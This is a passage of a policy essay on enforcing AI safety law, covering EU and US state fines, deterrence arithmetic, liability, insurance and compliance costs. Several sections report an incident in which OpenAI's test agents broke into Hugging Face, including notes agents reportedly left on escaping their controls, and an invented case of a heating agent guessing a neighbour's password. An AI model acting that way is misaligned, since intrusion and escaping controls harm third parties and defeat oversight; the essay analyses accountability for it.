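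Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. But it now also supervises AI systems that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

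The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act is the closest guide to what may follow. The Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph believes that companies took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

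If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, it will have acted about as quickly as it did against X. The X case led to a €120 million fine two years later, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would come around the end of 2028, after developers had replaced the models involved several times.

Enforcement against AI developers may well be slower. Christoph writes that the Digital Services Act had more enforcement staff, and that they had experience from years of competition cases. Much of the X case also concerned things officials could see, such as the blue ticks the platform sold. Checking a developer's risk assessment can require access to a model and people who know how to test it.

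The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups, joined by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also call for the capacity to verify what developers declare about compute and evaluation results. The second request seems more urgent, because without that capacity the Commission would have to build its cases largely from the companies' own answers.

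### State fines and consumer law

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before it was amended, the act would have allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, every 18 minutes. Even for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the heavier duties, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with 3 per cent under the EU Act.

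The state inquiries into OpenAI began before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and they were about consumer issues. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of topics, which included advertising, health data, minors and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users). ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* names New York and Colorado among the states leading the investigation. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Florida had already sued the company, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks.

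After the intrusion, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the tests involved until it could show that they were under control. The letter had no legal force, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena, announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), the same day the AI Office sent its first requests.

The 16 requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cover one event in much more detail than the first questions from Brussels did. The Attorney General asks for all documents about the tests, the names of everyone at OpenAI who took part in them, and records of any other break-ins by the company's models. He also asks for notes that agents reportedly left for future versions of themselves, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls.

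One request is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. The list would give the state possible witnesses, but OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics, which might worry the people on it.

Alabama relies on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer law. Such laws let a state act before its legislature passes a law on AI, and they cover far more conduct than SB 53. But the state normally has to connect the conduct to a deceptive or unfair practice in trade. OpenAI can argue that a failed experiment on an unreleased model deceived no customer in Alabama. The state would have a better case if OpenAI had advertised its testing as safe while staff were warning that it wasn't. California could act under SB 53 against a company that ignored its own safety framework, even if no customer had read it.

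California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his inquiry in September. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* says he announced the subpoena on 1 October, as part of a wider examination of cybersecurity risks from the company's models. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes Bonta on developers' "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks during testing. The phrase doesn't link the inquiry to SB 53 or any other statute. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

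Consumer laws can produce larger penalties than the AI laws, even though they set lower amounts per violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a company misled 400,000 customers about its safety practices and a court counted each customer as one violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

### When a fine deters

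Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €30 billion could release a model a month early by skipping a legally required safety assessment, and the extra month is worth €200 million to it. All figures in this calculation are illustrative, and California's $1 million is treated as €1 million to keep to one currency.

If *p* is the chance that the developer ends up paying and *F* is the fine, then

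expected penalty = *p* × *F*

The largest fine the Commission could impose is 3 per cent of turnover, or €900 million. If *p* is the probability of being fined, a developer that cares only about money will obey the law when *p* × €900 million is more than the €200 million it would gain by breaking it, so *p* must exceed about 22 per cent. A single fine of €1 million would not deter the developer, because even if it were certain to pay, it would still be €199 million better off.

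A 22 per cent chance is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the regulator has to discover the breach, prove it and defend the fine in court. If it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, the developer's chance of paying is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. The expected penalty is then €194 million, slightly too little to deter the breach.

The Commission may also impose a fine well below the maximum, and the developer may pay it years later but earn money from its lead immediately. The table shows how such changes affect the result.

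| What the developer pays if the regulator succeeds | Cost in € million | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One fine of €1 million | 1 | No chance is high enough |
| 250 fines of €1 million | 250 | 80% |
| A third of the EU maximum | 300 | 67% |
| The EU maximum after four years, discounted at 10% a year | 615 | 33% |
| The EU maximum at once | 900 | 22% |
| The EU maximum and three months without European sales | 2,400 | 8% |

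The second row depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 leaves open. Skipping one assessment could count as a single violation. An attorney general might argue for one violation per day, or for one each time staff used the model without a safeguard that the company's framework promised. According to Duball, OpenAI told 100 outside organisations that its models' misbehaviour might have affected them. Even if each notice represented a separate violation, which is doubtful, the maximum fine would be $100 million, too little to deter the developer in the example. To deter it, the state would need to prove more than 200 violations and be almost certain of winning.

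Reputation can change the result because customers may leave before any regulator proves anything. Let *q* be the chance that the public learns of the breach and *R* the business the developer then loses. The expected cost becomes

*p* × *F* + *q* × *R*

With a 10 per cent chance of a €900 million fine and a 50 per cent chance of losing €300 million in business, the expected cost is 90 + 150, or €240 million. The developer does better by obeying, although the fine alone wouldn't have deterred it. With California's €1 million fine, the expected cost would be only about €150 million, so the potential loss of business would have to reach about €400 million before the developer obeyed.

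Nobody can observe *R* in advance, and it may be small if customers mainly want the most capable model. Breaking the law also damages a company's reputation only if people find out, which gives companies a reason to hide incidents. Regulators can offset this by treating a company that reports its own failure more leniently than one that conceals it.

Having to withdraw a model from the European market can cost a developer more than any fine. The last row of the table assumes that the developer makes a fifth of its sales in Europe, so a three-month ban costs it €1.5 billion in revenue. An early ban would also take away some of the lead that made breaking the law attractive. But European hospitals, banks and software firms that had built on the model would lose access to it too, so the Commission may be most reluctant to ban the most widely used models. A ban also does little about unreleased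 models or downloaded copies of open-weight ones.

The EU's maximum fine deters a company least when it has a promising model and few sales. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million can be fined at most €15 million, while a month's lead over competitors might help it raise hundreds of millions from investors. The threat of an order keeping its model off the market matters far more to such a company than the fine.

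Many breaches will be careless rather than calculated, but fines can also make developers more careful. Suppose €10 million of extra security work would lower the chance of a fine by two percentage points. If the fine is €900 million, the work saves the developer €18 million on average, which is more than it costs. If the fine is €1 million, the work saves only €20,000, so the developer would need some other reason to do it, such as conscience or the prospect of paying damages to the victims.

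## Civil liability and insurance

The victim of an AI accident can sue for damages whether or not a regulator acts, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent harm. What the victim has to prove depends on the kind of claim.

### One accident and three kinds of claim

In this invented case, a developer sells access to a model, and a software firm uses it to build an agent that runs heating systems. A landlord buys the agent and tells it to cut his bills. His building shares a boiler with the house next door. One night in January the agent guesses the password to the neighbour's controls and turns off her heating while she is away. Her pipes burst, causing €80,000 of damage to her home. A design company that rents her ground floor has to close for a month and loses €50,000 of business.

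The developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes works around restrictions. The software firm could have limited the agent to the landlord's own controls. The landlord had switched off a setting that made the agent ask before acting.

To win a negligence claim, the neighbour must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. A well-known but disputed economic test treats a company as careless when

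*P* × *L* > *B*

where *P* is the chance of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *B* is the cost of preventing it. Suppose the software firm could expect one such accident a year among its customers, costing €130,000, and could have prevented it for €20,000. By this test it was careless. Suppose the developer would have had to spend €10 million on extra training to prevent €5 million of damage across all its customers' products. Skipping the training wasn't careless by this test, but failing to warn the software firm probably was, because a warning costs almost nothing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to argue that the benefits of AI agents outweigh even large risks.

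Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts traditionally apply this to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. If the law treated AI agents the same way, the neighbour would only have to prove that the agent turned off her heating and that this burst her pipes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also discusses vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. The landlord might likewise be liable for harm the agent causes, as he would be for a caretaker he employed.

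American courts made product liability strict in the mid-twentieth century because victims of defective products struggled to prove the manufacturer's negligence. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), it has since moved back towards negligence, except for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle. A claimant who objects to a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative existed, and one who objects to its warnings must show that they were inadequate. Someone harmed by an AI agent could easily describe a safer agent, but would need expert witnesses, and probably the developer's own records, to describe a safer model that is still as useful.

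### Europe's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

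The neighbour would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive lets a court order the companies to disclose relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If the technology still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, the court presumes it once she shows that it is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The companies can rebut these presumptions.

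Both companies could owe her the full €80,000, because the model is a component of the agent. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design. If both are liable, she can collect the full amount from either, and they divide the cost afterwards under national law. If the developer pays and a court finds the software firm two-thirds to blame, the developer can recover about €53,000 from the firm, unless the firm is bankrupt. Contracts between the two companies can't reduce what she receives.

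| Claim | What the neighbour must prove | Who might have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused her loss | Software firm; developer, for not warning it; perhaps the landlord |
| Strict liability, if extended to agents | The agent caused her loss | Whoever the law makes responsible for agents |
| US product liability | A reasonable safer design or an inadequate warning, and that this caused her loss | Software firm; developer, if she can prove a fault in the model or its warnings |
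| EU directive | Defect, damage and causal link, with the help of presumptions | Software firm; developer, if the model was defective |

A developer may also blame a user who jailbroke its model by deliberately bypassing the safeguards. In negligence, it can argue that the jailbreak broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes allowing this argument only when the jailbreak was sophisticated, so that developers with weak safeguards can't use it to escape liability. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the liability of a company whose product was defective.

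The directive gives companies a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A company's own ignorance is irrelevant, so a developer gains little by avoiding tests. Member states can remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

The directive compensates only people, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work, so the design company would get nothing for the lost month. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't cover money lost through an AI agent either, and that JPMorgan makes its clients bear such losses. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the software firm had built its agent on such a model, only the firm would be liable to the neighbour under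 the directive.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove under national law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a replacement. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. The product directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service, so it would probably not cover an accident with a model still in testing. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, but that Act's fines do not compensate people who suffer damage.

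### American lawsuits

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant over the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, but at the end of July it didn't want to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power instead. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought he was hinting that his company was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. Hugging Face also wanted the full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. In a lawsuit, Hugging Face could have asked the court to order OpenAI to disclose the records.

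A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, seeking a court order against further unauthorised access to computers (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The nonprofit says OpenAI disabled safeguards against hacking and gave its agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. The agents didn't break into the nonprofit's own systems, but it says it was harmed because it had to divert work and resources to responding to the incident, a less direct injury than Hugging Face's.

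The nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the statute, along with OpenAI's view that the suit is "completely without merit". Even without that defence available to OpenAI, the nonprofit still has to show that the company acted "knowingly", and it alleges actual knowledge or wilful blindness.

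California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim that lets a state act over harm to the public without finding an individual victim. According to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026), the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and pay penalties for money it made from the high-risk parts of its business. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for problems that other developers share. The Florida Attorney General, who is suing over harm to residents, also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

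Other courts have begun to apply product liability law to software design. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York court refused to dismiss negligence and product liability claims over a platform's algorithm. A federal judge in Florida ruled similarly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a boy who killed himself after using a chatbot. These rulings let the claims go ahead but didn't decide whether the products were defective.

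### Can courts keep up?

Negligence seems well suited to a technology that changes every few months, because courts can apply a broad standard such as "reasonable care" to current practice. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes the standard of a "reasonable AI developer", meaning a prudent expert in the field. Senate negotiators are also considering a federal duty of care, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

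A company can be negligent even if it takes the same precautions as the rest of its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tug companies supplied radios. By the same reasoning, OpenAI wouldn't escape a negligence claim just by showing that its rivals tested models the same way.

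But court rulings come late. A case over an accident in early 2027 might reach trial in 2029 and an appeal in 2030. Many cases settle before then, often confidentially, so other developers learn nothing from them. The threat of damages can still lead companies to take precautions immediately if they can predict roughly what a court will expect, as the software firm could in the heating case. It is less effective for a new kind of failure, where experts disagree about the right precaution.

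Under strict liability, victims must still prove what caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that the company took too few precautions. *Acting with AI* (2026) would normally divide responsibility by examining how the user and the agent planned the task together, but it accepts that strict liability serves victims better when evidence of that planning is unavailable. The disadvantage is that a careful company pays as much per accident as a careless one, though it still has a reason to be careful because it has fewer accidents.

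No form of liability works fully when the damage exceeds the developer's assets. Suppose a developer with €200 million in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of causing €5 billion of damage. The expected harm is €50 million, but the developer's expected payment is €2 million, because it can't lose more than it owns. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than €2 million on removing the risk.

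If an AI agent costs a million people €20 each, the total loss is €20 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over €20. Group actions can combine such claims if the victims know what happened to them. When agents from many companies cause harm together, for instance by disrupting a market, victims may be unable to identify a defendant.

### Frameworks and audits as evidence

A company's published safety framework can help either side in court. The developer can show that it followed a serious plan and that an auditor checked it, while the claimant can show that the developer broke its promises. If the developer's risk report described the danger that later led to the accident, the claimant can also use that report, because it makes the accident hard to call unforeseeable. *Operational Agency* treats logs and risk assessments as evidence of how a developer behaved. In the heating case,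 the neighbour's best evidence would be the developer's test results.

Fear of such claims adds to the incentive to promise little. It may also lead companies to leave known risks out of their reports and to prefer auditors who write vaguely. Companies can't weaken mandatory rules this way. Under the EU directive, a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Ignoring the voluntary Code of Practice wouldn't trigger this presumption. Obeying the law is a defence only if obedience itself caused the defect.

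Some people want to go further and give legal protection to companies that comply. In 2025 Dean Ball proposed protecting developers certified by private bodies from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. This protection would reward companies for accepting outside scrutiny and give them less reason to hide bad results. It would also prevent a jury that knows about an accident from deciding, years later, that a method experts had recommended was careless.

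The value of a liability shield depends on the standard a developer must meet to get it. If California shielded every developer that followed its own framework, companies would set the terms of their own immunity. A standard can also go out of date, and a shielded company has little reason to do more than the standard requires. Shielding the developer also leaves others to bear the loss. The neighbour could collect only from the software firm, or from nobody if that firm went bankrupt.

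A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would be a better compromise. It could apply only to risks that an independent audit had recently examined, and lapse if the company learned of a danger and did nothing. Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower protection, for auditors and safety researchers acting in good faith, and want it designed so that victims still have someone to sue.

### What insurers cover

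The neighbour will probably call her home insurer first. The insurer can take over her claim under the EU directive once it has paid her. It has lawyers and sees many similar accidents, so it is a stronger opponent for an AI company than she is.

The companies may be insured too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes three kinds of existing policy that might pay:

- Technology errors and omissions insurance, if a negligently built agent gives wrong information, creates a bug or makes a financial transaction in breach of contract.
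- Commercial general liability insurance, if AI in a physical product injures someone or damages property.
- Cyber insurance, in unusual cases where an agent creates a security flaw or worsens a data breach.

The heating accident best fits the general liability policy. Few policies mentioned AI when Trout wrote in December 2025, so an insurer could dispute the claim. Courts, however, tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but insurers were adding more AI exclusions as losses grew. Policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for AI exclusions, and to require frontier developers that win public contracts to hold explicit cover.

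### Can premiums reward safer companies?

Insurance can make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting their practices, refusing cover without certain safeguards and charging riskier customers more. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, argues that these measures can outweigh the moral hazard, especially for rare disasters that managers tend to ignore. An insured company has to pay for that risk every year through its premium, even if no disaster happens while its current managers are in charge.

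Suppose two developers each buy €500 million of cover against an accident that would use all of it. One has a 1 per cent chance of such an accident each year and the other 0.5 per cent. Before the insurer's costs and profit, fair premiums are €5 million and €2.5 million. The riskier company can therefore save €2.5 million a year by becoming as safe as its rival. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges both €3.75 million, and neither saves anything by becoming safer.

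Car insurers learn who is risky from millions of claims, but an insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers and perhaps no major claims. It would have to rely on audits and incident reports, despite their weaknesses. Competition may make things worse, since insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. A limit on cover also weakens the developer's incentive to reduce risk. If an accident would do €5 billion of damage, halving a 1 per cent annual risk is worth €25 million a year to society, but with cover limited to €500 million it saves the developer only €2.5 million in premiums.

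Trout doesn't expect the market to solve this alone and proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only. A single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, ideally as a mutual owned by the developers it insures. Each developer would then share the cost of its rivals' accidents and have a reason to insist that they take precautions. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because it would still bear the risk itself. The government would have to watch the mutual closely, since its members could use the safety conditions they set for one another to keep out a new competitor.

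## What compliance costs and how the cost falls on large and small firms

To comply with safety rules, a developer pays for lawyers, testers and auditors as well as insurance. Much of this work is needed whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company can spread the cost over far more sales, so a law that is a minor expense for it can be a serious one for a small firm.

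### Fixed costs and costs that grow

SB 53's requirements to write a safety framework and run an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns impose mostly fixed costs, which hardly change with the company's size. Illinois's annual audit will also be a largely fixed cost, although auditors will need longer for a company with many models.

Other costs rise with each new model, which the developer has to test and describe in a report. Monitoring costs rise with use, because software has to check what the models do and people have to look into the alerts. Altogether,

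yearly cost = *F* + *m* × *N* + *u* × *Q*

where *F* is the fixed cost, *N* the number of new models, *m* the cost of testing and documenting each one, *Q* the amount of use and *u* the cost of monitoring one unit of use. The monitoring term grows roughly in line with sales, so it takes a similar share of revenue from every firm. The fixed costs and the cost per model weigh more heavily on a firm with few sales.

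Paperwork may well cost developers less than the security measures themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened security around training and testing, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. No law required it to do this. A fair estimate of a law's cost should therefore count only the work a company wouldn't have done anyway, and nobody outside the company knows how much that is.

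### Published estimates

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of European rules for general-purpose models of three sizes. The group, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules for such models, first worked out what a developer invests in a model, including chips, other hardware, energy and a year of staff time. It then priced the extra work:

- For internal tests, it assumed five additional people at San Francisco salaries for three months, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in training compute.
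- For outside evaluations, it asked experts and looked at prices in other regulated industries, such as cars and medical devices.
- For documents and quality management, it used figures from the European Commission's own assessment of the AI Act.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
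| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

The largest model uses a hundred times as much compute as the smallest and requires 33 times the investment, but costs less than twice as much to bring into compliance. Nearly all of the compliance cost is effectively fixed per model.

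The percentages are probably too low for a small firm. The Future Society assumed that developers buy their chips and spend €41 million on staff for every model, a figure it derived from OpenAI's spending in 2022. If a firm spent only €5 million on staff, its investment in the smallest model would be about €24 million, and compliance would cost more than 3 per cent of that. Renting chips for a single training run would reduce the investment and raise the percentage further.

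The estimate also predates the final Act. It is based on a draft by the European Parliament and leaves out the cost of the security measures, incident reports and six-monthly updates that the Code of Practice now requires. The Code does not estimate these costs. It states only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

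Much higher European figures are for the Act's other main set of duties, which applies to high-risk uses such as hiring software, and don't measure what a model developer's own duties will cost. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a Commission estimate that the high-risk duties would add 6 to 10 per cent to the investment in a system. Germany's statistical office later put their cost at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year.

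The closest official American estimate is for a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's since-rescinded executive order on AI. The rule would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) explains that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that a California assessment used for lawyers, each company would have spent about $33,500 a year.

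Three business associations told the department that the estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 per company. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but official ones can be poor too. Rinehart cites a government review that found one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million.

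None of these figures covers SB 53, which requires much more than a quarterly survey. A developer that releases several large models a year could plausibly spend a few million dollars on testing and documentation, with additional costs for security and monitoring.

### The same cost for three firms

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each firm pays a fixed $10 million a year to comply, plus 1 per cent of its revenue for monitoring.

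| Yearly revenue | Fixed cost as share of revenue | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 1% | 1.05% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1% | 2.7% |
| $50 million | 20% | 1% | 21% |

The largest firm earns $10 million in about four and a half hours. The smallest could use the same sum to pay 40 engineers $250,000 each.

Measuring the cost against revenue can exaggerate the burden, though, because investors fund many AI start-ups. If the firm with $50 million in revenue spends $1 billion a year on developing models, the fixed cost equals 1 per cent of that spending. The Future Society put the investment behind a 10^26 model at about €2 billion in 2023. Computing has become cheaper since, but a company that trains a model above California's threshold is still unlikely to be short of money.

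### What the $500 million exemption does

California, New York and Illinois exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the heavier duties. If those duties account for the whole $10 million fixed cost in the example, the exemption cuts the smallest firm's cost from 20 per cent of revenue to zero. The firm with $600 million in revenue still pays 1.7 per cent, which is now the highest share of any firm in the example and 33 times the largest firm's.

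A revenue threshold also creates a jump in compliance costs. A firm with $500 million in revenue pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays $10 million. If the firm keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar as profit, its total profit stays below what it earned at $500 million until revenue reaches $550 million.

Whether a firm would hold back depends on how fast it is growing. A firm whose revenue doubles every year goes from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, and would be foolish to turn customers away. At 5 per cent annual growth, the same increase takes about two years, so the firm would have a real incentive to hold back. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, such a firm could also delay a large contract from December to January. It couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting in two, because affiliates' revenue counts.

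### Lighter duties and their price in safety

A small firm can build a dangerous model. Suppose a developer has a chance *p* each year of causing a $5 billion accident, and that duties costing $10 million would halve it. The duties are worth their cost to society when

½ × *p* × $5 billion > $10 million

which means when *p* is above 0.4 per cent. The firm's revenue appears nowhere in this calculation. It matters only because a firm that can't find the $10 million may close, and its customers would then lose whatever good its models did. That is a reason to make compliance cheaper for a small firm with a risky model, or to help it pay, rather than to excuse it.

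New York's law exempts small developers and universities engaged in academic research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The law's earlier text reached further in one respect, covering developers that spent at least $100 million on compute and extending to smaller models that they derived from large ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A test based on spending would cover a well-funded laboratory even if it had no sales.

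Tiers replace one large jump in requirements with several smaller ones. The FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in July 2026, has three tiers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes them.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A report on each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
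| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months | A safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

A company at the bottom of the large tier spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so a $10 million compliance cost would equal 3 per cent of its annual AI spending. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, defends the design by saying it spares "the startups and innovators driving America’s AI ecosystem" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

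The safety drawback is that officials might have limited power over a small developer with an alarming model. The bill would let them raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them for such a developer. The Commerce Secretary could suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but this power would not cover a developer below 10^26 operations.

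The EU's simpler terms for small firms reduce safety less than an exemption would, because the firms still have to assess their models. But the AI Office learns less about these firms, which may have the least experience with safety work.

Relief for open-weight models helps both the small firms that develop them and those that build on them without paying a large competitor. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, and that safety law shouldn't become a way of regulating them. But nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the EU is sensible to end its open-source exemption when a model poses systemic risk.

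Shared facilities lower the cost of compliance without relaxing the requirements. SB 53 set up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing, according to the California Legislature. If a testing centre cost $12 million a year and 15 developers split the cost equally, each would pay $800,000 a year instead of building its own. A state could also subsidise safety work directly. In the theoretical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an overly strict standard can drive the supplier of the underlying AI model out of the market, while a subsidy makes investment in safety cheaper.

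Shared testing would leave taxpayers bearing part of a cost that developers create. If every developer used the same tests, a flaw in one test would also distort the results for all of them. Shared testing still reduces safety less than the other remedies, provided the testing centre keeps its tests secret from the people who train the models.

### Raising rivals' costs and capturing the regulator

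A large company may have reason to welcome a rule that costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from something that makes its own production more expensive, provided that its competitors' costs rise enough to push up the market price by more than the firm's own average cost increases.

Suppose a monitoring rule adds 10 cents to the leading developer's cost of processing a million tokens and 30 cents to its rivals' cost, and the market price rises by 25 cents. The leader gains 15 cents on every million tokens it still sells, while its rivals lose 5 cents. Customers pay for the leader's gain through the higher price. Unlike a price war, raising rivals' costs this way costs the leader nothing up front and works even if no rival goes out of business.

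A fixed cost, by contrast, doesn't make each additional sale more expensive, so it helps the leader mainly by driving rivals out or discouraging new ones. If a rule that cost each firm $10 million closed the firm with $50 million in sales, and the leader picked up half of those sales at a profit of 50 cents on the dollar, the leader would gain $12.5 million a year against its $10 million compliance cost. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that compliance costs can reinforce existing concentration in AI.

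George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want, which is known as regulatory capture. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of people who each lose a little won't. Capture can produce weak rules that spare the whole industry or strict ones that keep newcomers out, so a law's strictness doesn't show whether companies have captured it.

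Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. According to the California State Assembly, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The last change helps explain why the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law ten months later.

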